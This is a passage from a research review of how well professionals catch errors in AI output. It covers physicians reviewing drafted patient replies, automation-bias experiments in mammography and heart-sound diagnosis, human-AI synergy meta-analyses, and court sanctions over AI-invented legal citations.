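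The portal study does not clearly support the expectation that reviewers miss omissions more often than wrong facts. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, reported that the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of each kind of error. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the draft that overlooked the child's ketoacidosis.

The type of omission may explain why there was no clear gap. The two drafts with omissions failed to mention an emergency, but the patient's message, with its warning signs, was on the same screen, and physicians are trained to recognize that such symptoms call for urgent care. A physician would have no such clue if a draft left out an allergy that came up once in a 15-minute conversation. The study had only two errors of each type, so it could not have detected a moderate difference anyway.

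Other studies have found higher catch rates for omissions, under easier conditions. In *CARE* (2026), clinicians reviewed AI summaries of medical documents, some with software that flagged possible problems and some without. Fox and colleagues report that clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions, and call this an optimistic upper bound. The clinicians in *CARE* highlighted about 33 passages per review, and highlighting that much will cover some of the missing facts even if the clinician hasn't decided that they belong in the summary.

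In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone. For example, a conclusion might lack the word "no" when the findings above it are all normal. On average, the radiologists found 61.8% of the omissions, but individual results ranged from 42% to 92%. A hospital therefore can't assume that any one reviewer will perform near the average.

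There is no published figure for how often professionals notice that the main statement of a fact is missing when a mention survives elsewhere. For example, a note might leave a penicillin allergy out of the allergy list but mention it in passing in the patient's history. A reviewer who remembers seeing the word "penicillin" may assume the note is complete. Fox and colleagues found that every automated method they tested had trouble with such cases. More generally, the AI checkers they tested were much better at spotting added or altered content than missing content, so a second AI is not an easy substitute for a human reader here.

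AI-drafted replies to patients also omit questions. In the Dartmouth study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small AI models without special instructions did so in 2%. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. As with the missing liver findings in the invented trial, checking the draft's statements would not reveal what it left out.

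The table compares the studies that come closest to measuring what reviewers catch.

| Study | Reviewers and text | Errors | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians, 18 AI-drafted replies each | Four planted | About 33% caught on average | None |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | Six physicians, 50 AI-drafted notes each | One natural invented entry | Five of six removed it | The same physicians' manual notes |
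| Small and colleagues | Ten residents, 100 pairs of hospital courses | Natural, not counted before editing | No catch rate; edited AI versions rated slightly worse for invented content | Human-written versions |
| *CARE* | Clinicians, AI summaries of medical documents | Omissions | 50.4% found | Review with software flags |
| *For the record* | Clinicians, speech-recognition notes | Natural | Significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% | Notes before review |

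### Lawyers, medical writers and translators

Researchers have not established how often lawyers catch AI errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reviews the rules and guidance on AI in New York's courts and the research lawyers would need to follow them. Williams, who works for the state's courts and the University at Buffalo, divides the needed evidence into how often a tool fails, how serious the failure is, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Existing studies of legal AI cover only how often particular tools failed at particular times.

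In those studies, general-purpose models answered questions about case law incorrectly 58–82% of the time, and commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. The models tested may be out of date, but with any model, a firm also needs to know how many of the errors its lawyers catch, which the studies didn't measure. If a tool gets 20% of its answers wrong and lawyers catch nine in ten of those errors, 2% of the answers they rely on will be wrong. If they catch errors only as often as the physicians in the portal study did, about 13% will be.

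New York's courts nonetheless rely on review. Since June 2026, judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires people who use AI to review their filings carefully and make sure they contain no fabricated cases. Williams considers this workable for citations but concludes that reviewing the output cannot meet the duty "even in principle", because nothing in a draft shows that a precedent is missing.

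That conclusion is a little too strong. Some physicians in the portal study did catch the omissions, because they knew what a good reply should contain. An experienced lawyer may also notice that a brief on a familiar question lacks the leading case. The argument is more convincing for unfamiliar areas of law, and for people who represent themselves, who have the same duty to check but much less legal knowledge.

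Researchers could use Biro and colleagues' method to measure what share of errors lawyers catch. They could plant an invented case, a misquotation and a missing precedent in a set of AI-drafted briefs, ask lawyers to prepare them for filing, and count the errors that remain. The same design would work for contracts, with an altered payment term or a missing liability clause.

The Takeda, Merck and Resaro results described earlier also don't show how many of the AI's errors the medical writers caught. A catch rate should be easier to measure in medical writing than in law, because the trial tables provide a fixed standard. It also can't be calculated from the approval records that brokerage firms must keep, because those records don't show which errors the principal overlooked.

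Translators have corrected machine output for much longer, a task known as post-editing. Researchers usually judge post-editing by the quality of the final text, not by the share of errors removed. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared several translation systems and two groups of editors, translators and language technology experts, on specialised texts. Both groups improved the machine's output significantly. But when the translators worked on poor output from eTranslation, the European Commission's system, their final versions still scored fairly low, while the language technology experts produced good final versions from the same output.

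The translators' result suggests that human review may not make up for a weak drafting tool, although the other group did not show the same pattern. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 professional post-editors working in two translation directions, some of whom saw possible errors highlighted. How much the highlights helped depended heavily on the subject of the text, the language and the editor's speed. A company that translates patient leaflets into several languages would therefore need to test its reviewers in each language, preferably on leaflets.

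## Do professionals overrule wrong AI recommendations?

Professionals overrule some wrong AI recommendations but accept many others. In several experiments, they followed the AI in a third to a little over half of the cases where it was wrong, and trainees usually did so more often than specialists. Nearly all of this research comes from medicine, where an AI suggests a diagnosis or risk category and a clinician makes the final decision. Checking one recommendation is simpler than checking a document. It is also easier to study, because the researchers know the right answer to every case and often choose when the AI will be wrong, so they can count how often people accept its errors.

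### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a trusted system breaks down. They call their 48 participants physicians, but the group consisted of 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents (who practise under supervision) and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. Participants had read beforehand that the AI was 96% accurate in validation.

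In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations so that the AI was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. To make the errors in the last ten easier to notice, they paired each of those sounds with a picture of a different recording.

As the AI became less accurate, participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the 58% is also the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that participants rejected. Random guessing would have caught about half, and a participant who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer.

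Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported the decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

Half of the participants worked under cognitive forcing, meaning they classified first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their classification. In the last block, this group scored 52% and the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected the cognitive forcing group to resist wrong advice better.

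Participants' initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the recordings had not become much harder. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants also became less confident in their initial answers, although these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

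This doesn't prove that judging first is harmful. The gap in the last block was little more than one answer in ten, individual scores varied widely, and the two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment. But in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, judging first made trainee teachers less susceptible to misleading advice, so its value may depend on the task.

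Real malfunctions may also be subtler than this one, or come and go. A doctor in a clinic would know more about the patient than the age group and sex that participants saw, but would have less time and more distractions. Because the last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, the researchers can't tell how much each contributed to the result.

### Two tests of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose that human oversight might count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person working unassisted.

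In the first block, participants with the AI scored 81%, while the AI alone was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the other three blocks, where the AI was failing, participants caught some of its errors and did better than the AI alone, but worse than people judging without it.

Oversight that does very little can pass either test. A doctor who accepts everything from an AI that is 90% accurate will also be 90% accurate, which may well be better than the doctor would do unassisted. Anyone who gets a single answer right will beat an AI that is always wrong. An organisation that wants to know what its reviewers contribute therefore needs both comparisons. A drug company using an AI drafting tool would have to count the errors in unreviewed drafts, reviewed drafts, and documents that people wrote without the tool.

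### Mammograms and brain scans

An earlier experiment found that radiologists were much less accurate when the AI was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggestion for each mammogram that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

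When the AI's suggested BI-RADS category was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in 20% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the very experienced in 46%. These last three figures may understate how often radiologists rejected a wrong suggestion, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist could reject the AI's choice but pick another wrong one.

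The experiment also lacked a comparison with radiologists working without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest, so the radiologists might have made some of the errors anyway.

*Automation bias in action*, a later paper by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, makes that comparison for ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first examined the mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they used a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the results published in July 2026. The final test set had 60 cases. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity,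 the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

The same people read the same images both times, so harder cases can't explain the drop. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less closely at the cancers the AI had missed, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cancer-free cases the AI marked something as suspicious, yet the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores may have reassured them. In one example, the AI gave its marks scores of only 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six out of ten to two. A false alarm also shows readers where to look and what to disagree with, whereas a cancer the AI misses has no mark to check.

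People handled false alarms less well in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries with and without an AI. When the AI flagged something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

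*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how readily radiologists accept mistakes made by AI and by other radiologists. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In this study, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, and saw marks made by either an AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. Telling them whether the first reading came from an AI or a radiologist raised the share of wrong readings they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

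Even so, the final decision was correct less often when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists, and the extra scrutiny did not remove enough of them. A hospital that installs a weaker tool could likewise see its reviewers catch a larger share of errors and still end up with more errors than before.

### Written cases and simulated consultations

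Two studies from 2026 used language models and tasks closer to ordinary clinical work. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast cases. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the residents chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate in the wrong risk band, and each resident saw only one of them.

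Among the ten early-stage residents, the share of correct choices fell from 77% with reasonable estimates to 45% with wrong ones. When the patient had cancer, it fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, scored 91% and 89%. Their median confidence rating for the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents.

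The wrong estimates were fairly easy to spot because they differed from the reasonable ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. A specialist who rejects a 20% risk for an obvious cancer may not notice a smaller error. Experience helped less in the mammogram studies, where even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Experience probably protects people best when they can easily see that the AI is wrong.

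The people who gain most from AI may also be the most exposed to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list helped less experienced physicians but made no significant difference to specialists. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, physicians' performance often stayed the same or got worse.

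A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may not have copied it, because a difficult case can mislead both. This problem affects most of these experiments, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) addressed it. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to them all, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140. The researchers could therefore check how often doctors matched the AI's wrong suggestions without seeing them.

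When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with the suggestions visible and 19 of 47 (40%) with them hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. The rate with hidden suggestions suggests that much of the agreement would have occurred without the AI, so studies that count all agreement with a wrong AI as automation bias may overstate the bias.

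The assistant was useful overall. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, they included a correct one in 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it. The gain was concentrated in the harder cases, and in the easiest quarter the doctors did slightly worse with the AI. The researchers chose unusually difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up, which probably made the AI seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

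Professionals' attitudes to an AI don't reliably predict whether they will follow it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The same paper describes a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice and mostly on their own judgment. AuntMinnieEurope reports that radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

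| Study | Reviewers | When the AI was wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and final-year students | 58% correct in the last block | 81% when the AI was 90% accurate |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 20%, 25% and 46% correct, rising with experience | 80–82% when the AI was right |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | Found 39% of the cancers the AI missed | 71% of the same cancers without AI |
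| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 radiology residents | 45% (early-stage) and 89% (advanced) correct | 77% and 91% when the AI was right |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors | 57% matched a wrong suggestion they could see | 40% matched one they could not see |

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It makes two comparisons, which resemble the two tests above. "Human augmentation" means that the combination does better than people alone, and "human–AI synergy" means that it also does better than the AI alone.

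The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

When people working alone outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either did alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54).

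Vaccaro and colleagues discuss three tasks from one set of experiments. Human participation raised accuracy above the AI's own in one and lowered it in another. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The people identifying birds could often tell when it was wrong, while those judging hotel reviews mostly could not.

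This is a problem for human review as a long-term safeguard, because as AI systems improve, professionals will outperform them on fewer tasks and their corrections will be more likely to do harm. That doesn't justify removing professionals from regulated work, where the law may require a person to decide or sign. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation, which compares people working with AI to people working without it, is a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. But it doesn't show whether the person improved on the AI alone.

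*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found the same overall pattern with generative AI. They built a system in which AI agents find the studies, extract the results and update the analysis. By 26 October 2026 it had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

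People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, so dividing the work may be more useful than having both do all of it. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

Some researchers think the experiments make people look worse than they are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session with 30 cases and no practice, and only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

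Berger and colleagues found tentative signs that human-AI combinations perform better when people receive feedback. The difference was clearest in studies where the AI explained its answers. In those studies, combinations tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone when people also received feedback (g = 0.30), and did worse when they did not (g = −0.31). No study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so something else may explain the difference. The objection is still fair, but reviewers of regulated documents may not get much feedback either. A medical writer who misses an error in a study report may never hear about it, so years of practice could teach the writer little about the tool's weaknesses.

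### Evidence that people add value

Some results are clearly better than the averages. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and GPT-4o, an older model, answered 71% correctly. People working with GPT-4o did better than the model alone. They also improved on questions that the model could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

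The second readers in the Strasbourg mammogram study also corrected more errors than they introduced. The paper's counts imply that they corrected 213 of the 446 errors that AI and radiologists together made in the first readings, and introduced 68 new ones. More than half of the original errors remained.

The strongest evidence that AI can help professionals comes from large screening trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 participants. AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial also found no sign that more cancers surfaced between screening rounds. In a colonoscopy trial, AI support raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth from 40% to 55%.

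These trials compared AI-supported care with ordinary care, so they show that AI can improve doctors' results, but not whether doctors improve on what the AI would achieve alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies, likewise found that most of the studies reported benefits for people working with AI, usually on short-term measures of a single task.

People can also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An organisation that rewards its reviewers only for overruling the AI could lead them to reject more good advice.

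### From recommendations to documents

In the heart-sound experiment, many participants could classify the sounds correctly without help, and some gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong recommendation. Drug companies and law firms therefore can't assume that a reviewer, such as a medical officer, will catch an error just because the reviewer has the expertise to recognise it.

These experiments don't show how often reviewers would catch errors in documents. Participants saw one recommendation at a time and had to give their own answer to every case, whereas a study report contains hundreds of statements and nothing marks the one that is wrong. The physicians in the patient portal study first had to suspect that something in the text needed checking. Errors were also far more common in many of these experiments than they should be in a good drafting tool's output. The AI gave wrong answers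 for 30% of the mammograms in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and for all of the last ten heart sounds in another.

Reviewers can check documents against a source more easily than images or sounds. A medical writer who doubts a number can look it up in the trial tables, and a lawyer can look up a case, but a radiologist who doubts the AI can usually only look at the same image again. Access to sources should help reviewers catch wrong facts if they take the time to look. It helps less with omissions, which resemble the cancers that the AI failed to mark.

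The 2024 meta-analysis found more favourable results for creating content than for making decisions. On creative tasks, combinations of people and AI scored slightly above the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), though the gain was not statistically significant. Those experiments measured the quality of what people produced with an AI, not how many of its errors they removed. Writing a safety summary with an AI is creating content, so these experiments are weak evidence about the later decision whether to sign it.

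Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by testing the same error on its own and within a full draft. One group of medical writers would see a single false AI statement, such as "no liver abnormalities occurred", next to the trial tables and decide whether to accept it. Another group would receive the same statement on page 40 of a full draft. Comparing how often each group caught the error would show how much harder it is to find an error in a document than to reject one shown on its own.

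## What do the errors that got past review show?

Court filings are the best place to look for AI errors that professionals failed to catch, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the citations and judges often publish what they find. In the best-documented cases, several people could have checked the draft, but each left the checking to someone else. The records can't show how common this is, because they contain almost nothing about errors that lawyers caught before filing or that nobody has noticed.

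### Three counts of court cases

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began a worldwide database of court cases involving AI-invented material. It held just over 1,200 cases in early April 2026, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

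Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They usually had no lawyer to check what they filed, so only a minority of the 2,334 cases are failures of professional review.

Matthew Lee, a barrister in England, keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom. When he first wrote about a case, in February 2025, he knew of only two or three. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that the list reached 100 entries in October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, has separately searched published judgments from England and Wales. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) relays the result from the Guardian.

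| Collection | Cases | What it includes | Who filed the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | 2,334 worldwide | Mainly decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented content | Mostly people representing themselves |
| Lee | 100 in the UK | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations | 64% people representing themselves, 18% lawyers or their teams, 18% mixed or unclear |
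| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | At least 25 in England and Wales in 2026 | Published judgments that mention undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools | Often people representing themselves, but also legal professionals |

The three totals measure different things. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* leaves out, with some exceptions, cases in which one side merely accuses the other of using invented material. Lee includes suspected cases and warns that an entry does not prove anyone used AI. Lee's percentages are provisional, and the 64% includes a few borderline cases, such as lawyers who represented themselves.

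The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in Charlotin's database on 10 October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Charlotin told Robert that the database covers the United States particularly well because its court records are easier to get, so the high count doesn't mean American lawyers are unusually careless.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He thinks better AI models and tools largely explain the decline, but delays in recording and deciding cases may explain some of it. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it held for the fourth quarter, so Charlotin was probably still adding older decisions. Courts also take time to rule. In the two cases described next, about seven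 and ten months passed between the faulty brief and the penalty.

### A brief from the head of an AI subcommittee

*Leiske v. Kidd* was a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate cases. Richard Rollo, a partner at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief for the plaintiffs. He also chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use.

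According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo used the tool to help draft and condense the arguments, then gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. He filed the brief on 22 January 2026 without verifying the cited cases himself or rechecking the citations after their review. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained invented citations and quotations.

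Rollo's side filed a corrected brief the next day and attributed the error to the paralegal's review. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the judge, Will (2026), found that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The brief still cited a 2002 decision for the idea that fiduciaries, people who manage something on behalf of others, almost always have financial interests that align with those of the organisation they serve. That decision is about spending company money for personal benefit and does not contain this idea.

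The failed correction is more worrying than the original mistake, because by then everyone knew the tool had invented text. Deleting the quotation marks stops a sentence from being a false quotation, but someone still has to read the case to check whether it is true.

The signature on the brief showed very little about how the review had gone. Will had to order sworn statements to learn who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version. Will also ruled that a lawyer cannot meet the duty of reasonable inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

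In November 2026 the court ordered Rollo, who had by then accepted full responsibility, to pay $2,500. It spared the firm because the firm had taken precautions. The firm's policy of July 2025 required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training in AI ethics. These measures and the firm's limited trial are all part of human-in-command oversight, but the brief still went out with false law in it. This doesn't prove that the policy was useless, because the court would never have noticed the filings in which it worked.

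ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* describes a harsher penalty in a Chicago case, where the judge ordered the lawyer who signed the filing to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500.

### Five signatures in Kansas

More is known about the review chain in a Kansas patent case, because the judge made each lawyer explain in writing why they should not face sanctions. Lexos Media had sued the retailer Overstock, and in July 2025 Lexos's lawyers had to answer three motions. One was to exclude their technical expert for using an incomplete definition of a term in the patent. Two of the lawyers' responses contained false citations.

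The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), traced what each lawyer did:

- Sandeep Seth, whose practice consisted of himself and a paralegal, had responsibility for drafting, reviewing, finalising and filing both of those responses. He used generative AI for research and drafting and did not verify the authorities it produced.
- Michael Doell, a more junior lawyer at another firm, drafted some early sections of one response.
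- Christopher Joe, the lead lawyer, never looked at either document before filing.
- David Cooper, the local lawyer in Kansas, received the drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full, but no citation drew his attention, so he checked none.

Seth was therefore both the drafter and the main reviewer. He later told the court that he had been dealing with several family medical emergencies at the time. A second person assigned to check citations would have been useful in that situation, but the team had no one in that role. The team also did not ask the court for more time.

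The brief cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, a case that does not exist. The case number belonged to a social security appeal that the judge reading the brief had presided over. A search for *Hockett* would have quickly revealed the problem, but *Hockett* is the only invented case among the eleven numbered problems in the court's order. Most of the others are false quotations attributed to real cases, or real cases that don't support the argument.

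For example, the brief cited a patent decision to show that courts may accept experts who use a partly wrong definition, but in that decision the appeals court upheld the exclusion of expert evidence, partly because the evidence rested on a wrong definition. In a less serious error, the brief stated a rule correctly but quoted it from the wrong case, which probably wouldn't have misled the judge about the law.

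Cooper was a qualified lawyer who read every page and understood the arguments, but reading was not enough. An approval step that relies on reading alone can miss invented quotations, because they can look just like real ones until someone checks the case.

The court found that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11, which makes the signer responsible for a reasonable inquiry. SC Lawyers Weekly reports that Judge Robinson fined Cooper $1,000 and admonished Doell without a fine. Doell's signature was on the filing, although his supervisors had neither expected nor told him to carry out a substantive check.

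### Last-minute drafts and local lawyers

American lawyers who appear in a court where they are not members of the bar usually have to engage a local lawyer. The local lawyer is nominally an independent reviewer but may see the brief too late to check it.

A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules after the court discovered AI-invented authorities in a brief, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer, received no financial penalty. He had been sent the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

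An Oregon court was stricter in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. It ordered the local lawyer to pay $14,205.66, or 15% of the other side's costs and legal fees, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The lawyer must also attach the ruling to any future request to sponsor an out-of-state colleague in the district. Because courts treat the same role so differently, the size of a penalty is a poor guide to how badly the review failed.

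eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) describes a motion with AI errors that a New York lawyer and a local lawyer both signed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Opposing counsel had flagged a false quotation, and the judge's staff found the AI errors after a careful review. The court listed at least eight instances of false quotations, cases from the wrong jurisdiction or cases that did not support the argument. It fined the New York lawyer, who had drafted the motion, but not the local one. The court also knew of two other cases in which the New York lawyer had used AI.

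Opponents can therefore miss mistakes too, even though they gain from finding them. If the judge's staff had been busier that week, some of these errors might never have entered any database.

### A victim's statement written with Copilot

Some failures involve neither a lawyer nor an invented source. Bot Mutiny, again drawing on the Guardian, describes an English case of grievous bodily harm in which the investigating police officer needed a victim personal statement, a document used in court to explain how a crime has affected someone. The officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother in the case to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep.

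The Court of Appeal dismissed the offender's application to challenge a four-year sentence. But the judges said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, and the force removed the officer involved from frontline duty.

A reviewer could have compared this statement with the transcript and found nothing false, because the main fault was in the prompt, where the officer had asked the AI to make the account as moving as possible. Such a statement matters because it gives a person's own account. Preventing this requires deciding where staff may use AI at all. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended a limit of this kind, under which witnesses of fact in civil cases would have to declare that no AI tool had generated or influenced the substance of their statements.

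### Why the records give no error rate

The error rate is the number of faulty filings divided by the number of AI-assisted filings, and neither number is known. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", which is probably right compared with the volume of litigation. But the 2,334 cases would be a tiny share of ten million AI-assisted filings and a worrying share of 50,000.

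Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports an estimate by researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California that one in five federal complaints contains AI text.

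These estimates depend on software that detects AI writing, which makes many mistakes. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which detection accuracy fell from 70.3% to 4.6% after the text was paraphrased. It also cites evidence that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others. The estimates also cover complaints, which start a lawsuit and mostly set out facts, while the cases above involved later briefs and motions full of citations. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether a lawyer had checked the text.

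The number of faulty drafts is just as uncertain, because an error that a lawyer catches leaves no public trace. Suppose two firms each prepare 1,000 briefs with AI. At the first firm, 100 drafts contain an invented case and the lawyers catch 90 of them. At the second, 20 drafts contain one and the lawyers catch 10. Each firm files ten faulty briefs, so they would look identical in Charlotin's database, even though the first firm caught 90% of its faulty drafts and the second caught 50%.

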